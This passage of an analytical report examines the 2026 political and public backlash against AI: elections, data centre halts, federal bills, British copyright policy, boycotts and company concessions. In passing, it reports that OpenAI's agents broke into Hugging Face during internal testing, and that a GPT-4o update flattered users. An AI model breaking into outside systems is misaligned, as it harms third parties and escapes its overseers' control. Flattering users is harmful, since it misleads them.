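A small group can still decide a close race. Brown led by five points in Ohio, a lead that would have disappeared if about 2.5% of all voters had switched from him to Husted. The data center issue decided the seat if it persuaded at least that many people who would otherwise have voted Republican to choose Brown. This is possible, but many of the people who cared most about data centers must already have been Democrats. In Texas, an early count gave Hinojosa 56%, so roughly 6% of voters would have had to switch to change the result, and Abbott's own halt gave opponents of data centers less reason to vote against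 him.

Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI "booster," and it found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the following day were boosters. But that figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who won. If 87% of all House Republicans were boosters, 15 picked at random would include about 13 boosters, so the result would not be evidence that views on AI affected who lost.

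Party makes the comparison even harder. On data centers, the average Republican in Congress scored 3.64 out of 5 and the average Democrat 1.97. Voters who were angry about prices, the Iran war or President Trump voted against Republicans, and so removed supporters of data centers even if they didn't intend to. The same swing against Republicans gave Democrats a net gain of at least 262 state legislative seats, while Republicans had no net gain in any chamber when Bonatesta wrote.

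A fairer test would compare boosters and skeptics from the same party in districts that had voted alike in earlier elections. If the boosters lost more of their previous support, AI would be a more plausible cause. Researchers could also measure how much Democratic candidates gained where ads focused on AI. Curi reported that Democrats had attacked House Republicans in swing districts for voting in 2025 to block state AI laws, and had defeated incumbents in four states. But nearly every House Republican had voted for that bill, so the vote itself can't explain why some lost and others won.

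Lundry argues that this election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part people could see and vote against. The TrueDot survey supports this, since higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers, at 23%, while 15% chose harms from AI. But politicians react without waiting for proof. Husted's last-minute bill and Abbott's halt came from fear of what voters might do, and a senator who now believes Husted lost his seat because of AI may vote differently even if that belief is wrong.

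### Delays to data centers

The new governors could slow construction considerably in 2028. Texas accounts for 41% of the data center capacity companies plan to add in the United States that year, according to estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Curi cited. Counting Ohio, Georgia and Arizona as well, where Democrats also won, nearly two-thirds of the new capacity could face delays. The elections will probably have little effect before 2028 because most data centers due in 2027 are already under construction.

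Delaying two-thirds of the new capacity would set developers back much less than losing it. Suppose companies planned to open 90 data centers evenly over 2028, 60 of them in the affected states, and each of those 60 opened six months late. The 30 of those due in the second half of the year would slip into 2029, so 60 data centers would open in 2028 instead of 90, a third fewer. Developers would eventually get the delayed computing power, and they would keep everything they already had.

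How long the delays last depends on state legislatures. Hinojosa wants legislators to pass rules on water, electricity, air and property rights in a session that ends in mid-2027. A hold of more than six months would cause long delays in Texas, but most analysts Curi described didn't expect Democrats to block construction permanently. Companies that agree to pay for their own power could probably build again under the new rules.

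Investors reacted to the election before any legislature could. Smith reported that technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in market value in the days that followed. Besides the backlash against AI, investors may have been worried about taxes, antitrust cases or profits. Lower share prices can make it more expensive to raise money for data centers.

### Federal proposals, a lawsuit and the veto

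Since the summer, lawmakers have aimed more of their proposals at AI models themselves. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) described a growing willingness in September to regulate AI development, though it might not happen quickly. Smith wrote that Democrats would hold both chambers of Congress from January, and Curi reported that several supporters of AI safety rules had won or were about to win House seats.

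The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. This is a serious problem for supporters too, because precursors appear before superintelligence, and a definition that covers them early is also likely to cover useful products.

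In November Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) was a House priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would target the activity that many researchers consider most dangerous, without restricting ordinary chatbots. But engineers at AI companies already use models to write code for the next ones, so legislators would have to decide how much of that work a human must do, and inspectors would need access to the companies to check.

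Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the leaked text on October 16. Under the bill, the people who evaluate AI models would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one before Congress, and that Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

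The requirement to prove an imminent catastrophe could matter more than everything else in Anthropic's draft. Officials usually have incomplete evidence about an unreleased model, and by the time they could prove that a disaster was near, it might be too late to prevent it. A developer can sincerely support regulation and still propose a standard of proof so high that officials could rarely stop it. The draft became public and the company promised changes within days, which shows that even a technical clause can attract attention if someone leaks it.

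California instead sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI was testing those agents internally, so a victory for California could affect how companies evaluate models before release. OpenAI does not have to change anything because of the suit unless a judge orders changes or the company agrees to them in a settlement, as Meta did over harm to teenagers.

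| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Binding on developers? | Reaches model development? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes | Yes, through published plans and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, in effect from January 2027 | Not yet | Yes, in much the same way |
| Local data center bans of November 3 | Approved | Yes, within each community | No |
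| State halts in New York and Texas | In force for now | Yes, temporarily | Only by limiting computing power |
| Federal reviews of new models | Set up by executive order | No, companies may decline | Yes |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Released for comment in June | No | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | No | Yes, by outlawing some of it |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | A stated priority for 2027 | No | Yes |
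| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | No | Yes, mostly at release |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed | Only after a judgment or settlement | Possibly |

Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under a president who has promised never to stifle AI's growth. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the prospect of a veto favors light rules. The article's publisher, the libertarian Cato Institute, prefers such rules anyway, but the voting thresholds support the prediction. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, and most Senate bills need 60 votes even to reach a final vote.

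A strict law therefore needs the votes of many Republicans or Trump's signature. Trump might sign a testing bill if it also overrode state laws, which he has wanted to do since 2025, so a trade like the one in Obernolte and Trahan's draft seems the most likely result. Whether that would restrain developers more than current laws do depends on how strong the federal tests were and how much the states had to give up. Until a federal law passes, the binding American rules on model development are state laws that passed before the backlash reached the ballot.

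### Artists and copyright in Britain

In Britain, a public campaign has affected the rules on AI training more directly. In December 2024 the government proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, and called this its preferred option. Artists objected that they would have to track down every use of their work to protect it. More than 1,000 musicians put their names to an album of silent recordings in February 2025, and stars such as Elton John and Paul McCartney joined the protest.

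The campaign had support in the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of Parliament. Beeban Kidron, a filmmaker and member of the Lords, proposed making AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of this rule several times, but the elected House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed it each time. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 without the rule, but it required ministers to report on copyright and AI within nine months.

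In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, the government dropped the original plan. Ministers said they no longer had a preferred option and wanted more evidence before changing the law. The artists had stopped a rule that would have made AI training easier, but they hadn't won the disclosure they asked for. Existing copyright law, which is unclear about AI, stayed in place.

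They also had an easier task than campaigners for safety tests, since the government could satisfy them by doing nothing. British law also has limited reach. In a case against the developer Stability AI, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain, and in November 2025 the High Court rejected most of its remaining claims. A company that trains its models abroad may therefore be able to sell them in Britain without following the rules that the musicians defended.

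## Boycotts, protests and local opposition: what companies changed

The British musicians had to persuade a government, but campaigners can also pressure a company directly. A company may give in if resisting costs more than agreeing. If a boycott cost a company $20 million a month and its managers expected it to last six months, they would save money by granting any demand that cost less than $120 million. Rewording a contract or paying for a park could easily cost less. Delaying a new model might cost a leading developer billions, so a boycott would have to be many times larger to win a delay.

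Bad publicity can unsettle a company's investors, its staff and the towns where it wants to build, as well as reduce its sales.

### Evidence from earlier protests and boycotts

Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs*, measured how investors reacted to protests against American companies reported in The New York Times between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movements. For example, if a share would normally have risen 1% with the market but stayed flat when protesters appeared, they counted a 1% loss. The typical loss was between about 0.4% and 1%.

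Protests did more damage when they got more coverage or were about workers or consumers. They did less damage to companies that were already in the news often, perhaps because investors learned less from those protests. This is discouraging for opponents of AI, since few companies get more coverage than OpenAI or Google.

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) studied when boycotts win concessions, using boycotts that American newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. Roughly a third of the companies conceded something. Boycotts were more likely to win concessions when they attracted more media attention and when the company's reputation or sales had already fallen. King thinks they work mainly by threatening a company's reputation, since many people who join a boycott never bought much from the company.

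Neither study covers campaigns that newspapers ignored, which probably achieved less, so an ordinary boycott probably has less than a one-in-three chance of success. AI companies meet only one of King's conditions, because many people distrust them but their sales are growing fast. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) suggested in April that developers might regret neglecting their reputations once they sold shares to the public. Anthropic has since raised a record sum in its share sale, so investors don't seem to have punished it yet.

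### Staff who refuse work

In March 2018, news reports revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI under a contract called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned, as Pi, Lichner and colleagues recount in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). In June, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

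The employees won in three months, but the Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir, to continue the work. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and that December the Pentagon began offering its staff Google's Gemini models. The protest changed Google's conduct for several years but hardly affected what the military could buy.

Google employees have had less success against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Hundreds of workers have written letters and demonstrated, and Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins in 2024. The contract bars the companies from cutting off particular government agencies or halting service because of a boycott. Google could leave Maven by letting the contract expire, but it would have to break the Nimbus contract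 to leave. Customers who have seen a company give in to its staff can demand terms that prevent it from doing so again.

Both disputes were about who could use AI and for what. Employees who refused to train a model would threaten a much larger part of a developer's business. They might have more influence if enough of them refused, but executives would also have a stronger reason to replace them.

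### Customers who leave

QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, began in early 2026. Its first complaints were about politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to a group supporting President Trump, and the immigration agency ICE was screening job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, after OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Hours earlier, the government had moved to cut off Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day. Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Within days Altman admitted that the deal had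 looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance to the contract.

The lost subscriptions alone probably didn't force this change. By early March the organizers counted more than 1.5 million participants. If all of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost about $360 million a year, less than 2% of the more than $20 billion in annual revenue it was making by the end of 2025. But most people use ChatGPT for free, and if only one participant in 20 was a subscriber, the loss was about $18 million a year. Damage to OpenAI's reputation seems a better explanation, as King's research would suggest. Some of OpenAI's own employees also objected to the deal, so the boycott wasn't the only pressure on the company.

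Many of the people who left switched to Anthropic, which had just refused to do what they objected to. Customers in the earlier two-developer example would have to switch in the same way to change the result. But the people who switched to Anthropic were rewarding its position on military uses of AI, and few of them could have known how either company tested its models.

Customers have also changed which models a company offers, by complaining rather than boycotting. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, a few days after releasing it, because users reported that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. The company promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block future launches. When it replaced GPT-4o in August, other users who had grown attached to the model were so upset that OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. Developers respond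 quickly to complaints about products people use every day, but customers don't always want the safer model.

### Norms in creative work

The Writers Guild of America, the union for Hollywood's screenwriters, was on strike from May to September 2023. In the contract that ended the strike, studios agreed to tell writers when material they were given was AI-generated, and not to require them to use AI. The contract limits how studios, as customers of AI companies, use the technology. It doesn't stop developers from training models on scripts, a question the union and studios left unresolved. In a December 2025 vote held by the British actors' union Equity, nearly all the members who voted said they would refuse to let producers scan their bodies and faces.

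Artists also enforce norms against AI outside unions. That same month, the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes from the video game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its makers had used AI-generated images during development. Losing an honor without having broken any law is a strong form of social enforcement. But the penalty fell on a studio that had used AI rather than a company that develops it, and artists and game studios are a small part of the market for AI.

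Some of this hostility turns into abuse. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities. They classed 30% of posts as toxic in communities that exist to attack, defend or argue about AI, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. Within the same community, people who posted about practical measures against AI were less likely than others to post abuse.

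More than half of those measures aimed to keep writing and pictures out of AI training data. By July 2025, over a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, had chosen to block the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Unlike most of these tactics, blocking affects training without the developer's agreement. Developers can still use material they already have or pay for more, so blocking may raise their costs and win some artists a fee, but it gives developers no reason to test a model more carefully. A few opponents go further and supply deliberately faulty data, which could make models less reliable for everyone who uses them if it worked.

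### Protests outside developers' offices

In 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. He wanted the company to pause work on AGI until there were rules to make it safe. Pi and colleagues found no report of any dialogue between him and the company. That June, members of the campaign group PauseAI held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused the company of breaking a promise by releasing a Gemini model before publishing details of its safety tests, though Google had published those details by the time of the protest.

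These protesters asked developers to change how they train and release models, but they had little leverage. Most of them didn't work for the companies, and they couldn't deny the companies a permit. Their best hope was to get the attention of people with more influence, such as legislators, large customers or the companies' employees.

Violence attracts attention more reliably. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Research on earlier movements suggests that attacks like this are more likely to harm a cause than help it, though some evidence points the other way.

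In *Agenda Seeding*, Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. Violent protests had the opposite effect. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr., to separate the effect of violence from other differences between places, since rain keeps people off the streets but shouldn't directly change how they vote in November. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election.

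By contrast, Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* that voters in the Los Angeles area became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 riot. Both studies looked at large uprisings over grievances that many people recognized. A lone attack on an executive's home is less likely to win sympathy, and it lets the company talk about its employees' safety instead of its models. Most Americans who dislike AI dislike it only mildly, so opponents could lose much of their support.

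### How organizations resist

Pi and colleagues also studied what happens when people make specific demands about AI. They found 87 possible cases in a public database of AI incidents, earlier research and news reports. They kept 43 in which identifiable people had taken action and demanded something from an identifiable organization. The researchers sorted the outcomes into four levels:

- **Individual:** someone who was harmed gets compensation or has a decision reversed.
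- **System:** the organization changes or withdraws the AI system.
- **Structural:** policies, laws or the way a service works change more widely.
- **Minimal or unresolved:** the organization does little or nothing, or the dispute continues.

A single dispute could lead to changes at several levels. In 16 of the 43 cases, an organization abandoned a system or project, while six cases produced only symbolic changes or none. These figures can't be used to estimate how often opposition succeeds, because the researchers relied on well-publicized cases and stopped adding them when new ones revealed no new patterns. Many of the cases also involved government agencies or other users of AI, which can often give up a system more easily than its developer can.

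Organizations resisted in six main ways:

| Form of resistance | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Deny or play down harm | An eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Limit who can challenge them | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to a New York firm |
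| Defend the technology | Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Keep information secret | A data center company had officials in Peculiar, Missouri, sign nondisclosure agreements |
| Concede a little or delay | Amazon appealed a French fine for monitoring workers and continued the practice |

In August 2020, the government dropped the algorithm used to set grades in England's main school-leaving exams within days of students seeing their results. The algorithm had lowered nearly 40% of grades, the students knew whom to blame, and the government could use teachers' assessments instead. Disputes tended to end quickly when the harm was this clear and a replacement this easy. But winning in court didn't guarantee a quick change. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a formula that set disabled people's care budgets, and in March 2025 a judge held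 the state's health department in contempt because it still hadn't finished.

The two demands for a pause in AI development, Reichstadter's hunger strike and an open letter from March 2023, both failed. In the letter, thousands of people, including Elon Musk, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Pi and colleagues point out that the harm the letter warned of hadn't yet happened and that the demand threatened the industry's commercial plans.

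Campaigns over harm that had already happened led to bigger changes. After lawsuits, press coverage and pressure from regulators over harm to teenagers, the chatbot company Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. None of the individual lawsuits had been resolved at that point.

Authors who sued Anthropic for copying pirated books won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion, and the company agreed to destroy the pirated files, which it could then no longer keep as training data. But the judge had also ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought, so the case made pirating books expensive without stopping developers from training models.

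### Towns that withhold permission

Residents of Peculiar, Missouri, stopped a $1.5 billion data center proposed by Diode Ventures in 2024. Nondisclosure agreements had prevented elected officials from telling residents the details. A woman in Chesterton, Indiana, who had helped defeat a similar project, shared her campaign materials with the Peculiar residents. In October the town's board removed data centers from the list of permitted land uses, which ended the project.

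Energy Central's *Trump, tech giants seek to change data center narrative amid growing scrutiny* cites a report that local opponents blocked or delayed 20 data center projects worth $98 billion in the spring of 2025. Briefly's *Stargate is your friend, OpenAI tells locals near facilities* attributes the count to the research group Data Center Watch. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024, and cancellations reached a record in early 2026.

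Developers didn't lose all of that computing power. When Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025, it said it would look for another one nearby. Finding a replacement site may be harder in Pennsylvania, where Governor Josh Shapiro signed an order requiring local approval before the state issues permits, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech is on a charm offensive*.

Towns have more influence than most boycotters because a company can't easily build a data center without their permission. They also tend to win visible results, such as a blocked project or a lower power bill. A town council could in theory require outside tests of the models trained at a data center before granting a permit. But it would need experts to check the results, and the developer could train its models elsewhere and use the new site to serve customers.

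### What companies offered host communities

Companies first tried to change people's minds with advertising. Miller reported in *Data centers have a political problem* (2025) that technology companies and lobbyists were spending millions of dollars on advertisements and campaigns by the end of 2025 because they were alarmed by candidates who had won elections by opposing data centers. Meta later spent millions on television advertisements showing local people at work in its data center in Altoona, Iowa. Altman told a crowd in Michigan that a data center there could become "the site where cancer gets cured," The Next Web reported.

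Microsoft and OpenAI then pledged in January 2026 that residents wouldn't have to pay for the power the companies' data centers used, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). Microsoft linked its pledge to opposition from communities and politicians. OpenAI also promised to limit water use, and described its plans for particular sites in *Stargate Community*. In March seven companies, including Google, Meta and Amazon, joined a White House pledge to build or buy new power sources for their data centers and pay for grid upgrades, Fortune (2026) reported. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the White House has limited influence over utilities, which mostly answer to state and local regulators.

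None of this calmed the public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by August, AI chief executives and Republicans were in "full panic mode" and privately admitted they couldn't find a message to change opinion fast enough. The companies then made further offers.

On October 2 Amazon promised to spend more than $1 billion over five years in the counties that host its data centers. The money will pay for free community college, training in skilled trades and energy-saving home improvements, Capelouto reported in *Amazon launches new data center commitments* (2026). Amazon also promised to keep its data centers from raising local electricity bills and to publish their energy and water use every year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon vows $1 billion for data center towns, decries 'myths'*.

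Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, announced the program in *The race our nation can’t afford to lose* (Garman, 2026). He blamed some of the opposition on "misinformation and outright lies" and warned that the United States could lose the AI race because of the more than 100 moratoriums under consideration. He wrote that an average Amazon data center uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 42 households. If so, many fears about water are exaggerated, though the figure doesn't seem to include the water that power plants use to generate the data center's electricity.

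The $1 billion is a lot for the counties that receive it but very little for Amazon. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend more than $600 billion in 2026 on capital projects, mainly data centers (Huamani, 2026, *'It's impossible to build without them'*). If Amazon accounts for a quarter of that, the program's $200 million a year equals about 0.13% of its spending. Tech Policy Press reported that Texas alone lost roughly $1 billion in tax revenue to data center exemptions in 2025. Some of those data centers might have gone elsewhere without the exemptions, so the true loss was probably smaller.

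OpenAI made its largest offer on November 5, two days after voters decided against data centers in nearly every local measure. Its *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced promises to host communities and a "Compute Campus Policy Blueprint," which proposes rules for the whole industry. The company committed tens of millions of dollars to free school lunches, parks, emergency services and other local needs, as Curi reported in *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (2026).

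OpenAI also promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure, but only at future American campuses that it both owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). Other companies build many of the data centers it uses, including one in Saline, Michigan, that drew protesters in July. The developer Related Digital is building that data center for Oracle and OpenAI, so the promise may not apply there.

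The new name for data centers got a cooler reception. In Sataua's *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (2026), the brand strategist Allen Adamson said, "A campus implies a university, not a warehouse." Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Curi the company had chosen the name partly to start a conversation. According to Moon's *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact* (2026), OpenAI also said it had been working on its pledges before the vote. That is believable, but OpenAI could have anticipated the defeat, so the timing doesn't show whether voters caused the offer.

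### Costs the companies don't cover

A Senate report published in October gives reasons to doubt the promises about electricity. The offices of Elizabeth Warren and two other Democratic senators spent a year questioning seven companies that build or run data centers, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The report accuses major technology companies of misleading the public about costs and benefits, Popli wrote in *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers* (2026).

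None of the seven companies accepted that it should pay for all the new power infrastructure needed only because of its data centers, according to InternetUA's *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Popli's article. The companies said they would cover the direct cost of serving their sites, but added that new power plants and lines could benefit other customers too.

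A company can therefore claim to cover its share of the costs while residents' bills go up. Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion power plant because of a data center that will use 70% of the electricity. The company might pay $700 million and say it has covered its share. By the senators' standard, it should pay the full $1 billion, because the plant wouldn't be built without the data center. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy wants to buy a power plant, and analysts think the main reason is a huge data center that Meta is planning. The purchase could add $8 to $13 to an average customer's monthly bill. Meta denies that its project is responsible.

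The senators were also skeptical about jobs. A 100-megawatt site may employ only about 100 people once it is built, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*, though it can use as much electricity as 100,000 homes. Microsoft has said it will stop seeking tax breaks from the communities where it builds, but that promise may not cover state sales tax exemptions on computer equipment, which may be worth more to developers than property tax breaks.

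The report also criticized nondisclosure agreements, and the companies have changed more on this issue. Huamani reported that by October 22, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had said they had stopped requiring government officials to sign them, and Meta was reviewing its practice. This costs the companies little money, but it may matter more to opponents than a new park, because residents who learn about a project early have time to organize against it.

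### Which concessions reached the models

Sorted by what they changed, the companies' concessions look like this:

| Kind of concession | Examples | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public relations | Advertising campaigns; the name "compute campuses" | 2 |
| Payments and siting | January's electricity pledges; March's White House pledge; Microsoft's promise on local tax breaks; Amazon's program; fewer nondisclosure agreements; OpenAI's November promises; canceled or moved projects | 7 |
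| Product rules | Google's exit from Maven and its weapons pledge, since dropped; OpenAI's contract wording on surveillance; Hollywood's contract on AI; Character.AI's limits for minors | 4 |
| Model training or release | Anthropic's destruction of pirated books; OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update; its later return of GPT-4o | 3 |

Three of the 16 changes affected model training or release, and none of those three resulted from a boycott, a street protest or a town's refusal. Anthropic destroyed the books because of a lawsuit. OpenAI made the other two changes because customers disliked how a product they used had changed, and only the first of those two made the product safer. None of the three slowed the training of more powerful models.

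Outside pressure may also have influenced decisions not in the table, such as OpenAI's decision to halt a rollout in September 2026. However, the company cited safety concerns, and no boycotters had demanded the halt.

What companies changed depended partly on what people asked for. Most local campaigns wanted lower bills or no data center, and companies responded by offering money or moving the project. The few campaigns that asked for a change in AI training mostly demanded a complete pause, the most expensive concession a developer could make. An independent test before release would cost far less, and a large customer such as a bank could require one in its contract.

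## Does it matter that AI leaders seem out of touch?

Just after the November midterms, an interviewer asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, what it meant for the company that so many candidates had won by promising to halt data centers. Brockman said OpenAI had to explain better to communities how a data center could benefit them. Shultz (2026), in *OpenAI, Meta Float Post-Midterm PR Strategy*, found this answer condescending because it implied that voters objected only out of ignorance.

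If Brockman is right, executives could end the backlash by being more tactful, without changing how their companies train or release models. If he is wrong, campaigners who share embarrassing clips may win little more than a few apologies.

### How a leader's manner could change what people do

People judge a danger by more than how many people it is likely to kill. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described surveys in which people rated 81 hazards, from trampolines to nuclear reactor accidents. A risk seemed greater when people dreaded it, couldn't control it, hadn't chosen it or thought others got the benefits. They also wanted stricter regulation of such risks.

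AI can fit this description even for someone who chose to use a chatbot and likes it, because she has no say in whether its developer releases a stronger model. An executive who calls AI inevitable reminds her of that.

Trust in the people who manage a danger is also easier to lose than to gain. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic asked 103 students how 45 invented news items would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. The students said bad news would lower their trust more than good news would raise it.

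Peter Sandman, a consultant on disputes over risk, proposed the formula "risk = hazard + outrage." Hazard is the expected harm. Outrage depends largely on how the responsible organization behaves, including whether it asked permission, told the truth and listened. The formula isn't literal, since hazard and outrage have no common unit. But if Sandman is right, a company's behavior can increase opposition without making its product any more dangerous.

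An executive also gives people who are vaguely angry about AI a specific person to blame. Congress can summon Sam Altman to a hearing, and a board can try to dismiss him. But people can also blame AI without naming anyone. Cyrus Beschloss, whose firm polls young Americans, said in Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) that with AI "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause" of young people's troubles.

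People singled out in the backlash can also be attacked. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* reports that the man arrested over the firebombing of Altman's home had written a manifesto about AI's threat to humanity. Three days earlier, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a building project, and left a note reading "No Data Centers." Neither attack seems to have been a response to a careless remark.

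A remark can reveal something about how an executive would use power. Suppose a voter thinks half of AI executives would delay a profitable but risky model, and that executives who would delay it say something callous in 30% of long interviews, compared with 60% for those who wouldn't. After hearing a callous remark, the voter should lower the chance that this executive would delay the model from 50% to 33%. The remark is useful evidence, but far from proof. If editors cut clips so freely that executives who would delay the model seem callous in 50% of interviews, the chance falls only to 45%.

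Finally, politicians can gain by attacking an unpopular executive. It takes less work than writing a law on AI testing, and a short clip is easier to explain than a definition of "frontier model." The attack may build support for a law, or it may let politicians look tough without passing one.

### General Motors, Monsanto and BP

In November 1965 Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car companies of selling dangerous designs. General Motors had private detectives question Nader's acquaintances about his politics and sex life. Reporters exposed the investigation, and on March 22, 1966, the company's president, James Roche, apologized to a Senate subcommittee. That summer the Senate passed a vehicle safety bill 76 to 0 and the House passed its version 371 to 0. In September President Johnson signed the law, which gave the federal government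 power to set safety standards for new cars.

Congress would probably have passed some safety law without the scandal. Nearly 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year, the subcommittee had begun its hearings in 1965, and Johnson asked for a safety law days before GM admitted to the investigation. GM's conduct probably made the law stronger and sped its passage by leaving the industry with few defenders. In *The Politics of Auto Safety* (1966), the journalist Elizabeth Drew quoted a senator who said that GM's pursuit of Nader had outraged everyone. But GM had tried to discredit a critic instead of answering him, which is much worse than sounding arrogant.

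Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference in October 1999 that people had understandably taken the company's confidence in genetically modified crops for "condescension or indeed arrogance." The previous year, Monsanto had run a large advertising campaign in Britain, and a pollster's leaked memo described collapsing public support there. The week of Shapiro's speech, Monsanto promised not to sell "terminator" seeds, which would grow into plants with sterile seeds. In December it agreed to merge with a drug company, and the combined company later spun off the crop business.

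Nobody had shown that modified food made shoppers ill, so visible harm explains less of Monsanto's trouble than of GM's or BP's. Monsanto's manner probably made it a convenient villain. But Europeans also objected to what companies had done, especially to unlabeled soy that shoppers couldn't avoid. Supermarkets and governments had acted before Shapiro spoke, and his admission didn't change their position.

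On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive, called the volume of oil "tiny" compared with the ocean. On May 30 he apologized for the disruption to people's lives and told reporters that nobody wanted the spill over more than he did, then added, "I'd like my life back." The full remark is kinder than the famous part, but he was talking about getting his own life back after 11 people had died. In June Hayward attended a yacht race while oil was still leaking, and in July BP announced that he would step down.

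Hayward's remarks help explain why he lost his job so quickly, but they had little effect on what BP paid. The company agreed in June 2010 to set aside $20 billion for claims, and in 2015 it reached a civil settlement with federal and state governments worth about $20 billion. Most of that cost was due to the oil, the deaths and BP's legal fault, so the company would have faced a similar bill under a more courteous chief executive. Regulators tightened drilling rules, but Congress never passed a major law on offshore safety.

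GM's case is the most encouraging of these for people who want rules on AI models. The scandal broke while Congress was considering a bill on car design, so senators could turn their anger into law. If an AI executive disgraced himself when no such bill was ready, he might simply lose his job, as Hayward did.

### What AI executives said, in context

In May 2026 Axios reported that executives at several leading AI companies had been surprised by how negative public opinion was. The bluntest quotation, "We don't really see that," came from someone outside those companies, Rahul Vohra, who runs a company that makes an AI email assistant. By August, AI chiefs were privately panicking about the public mood, so they can no longer claim to be unaware of the polls.

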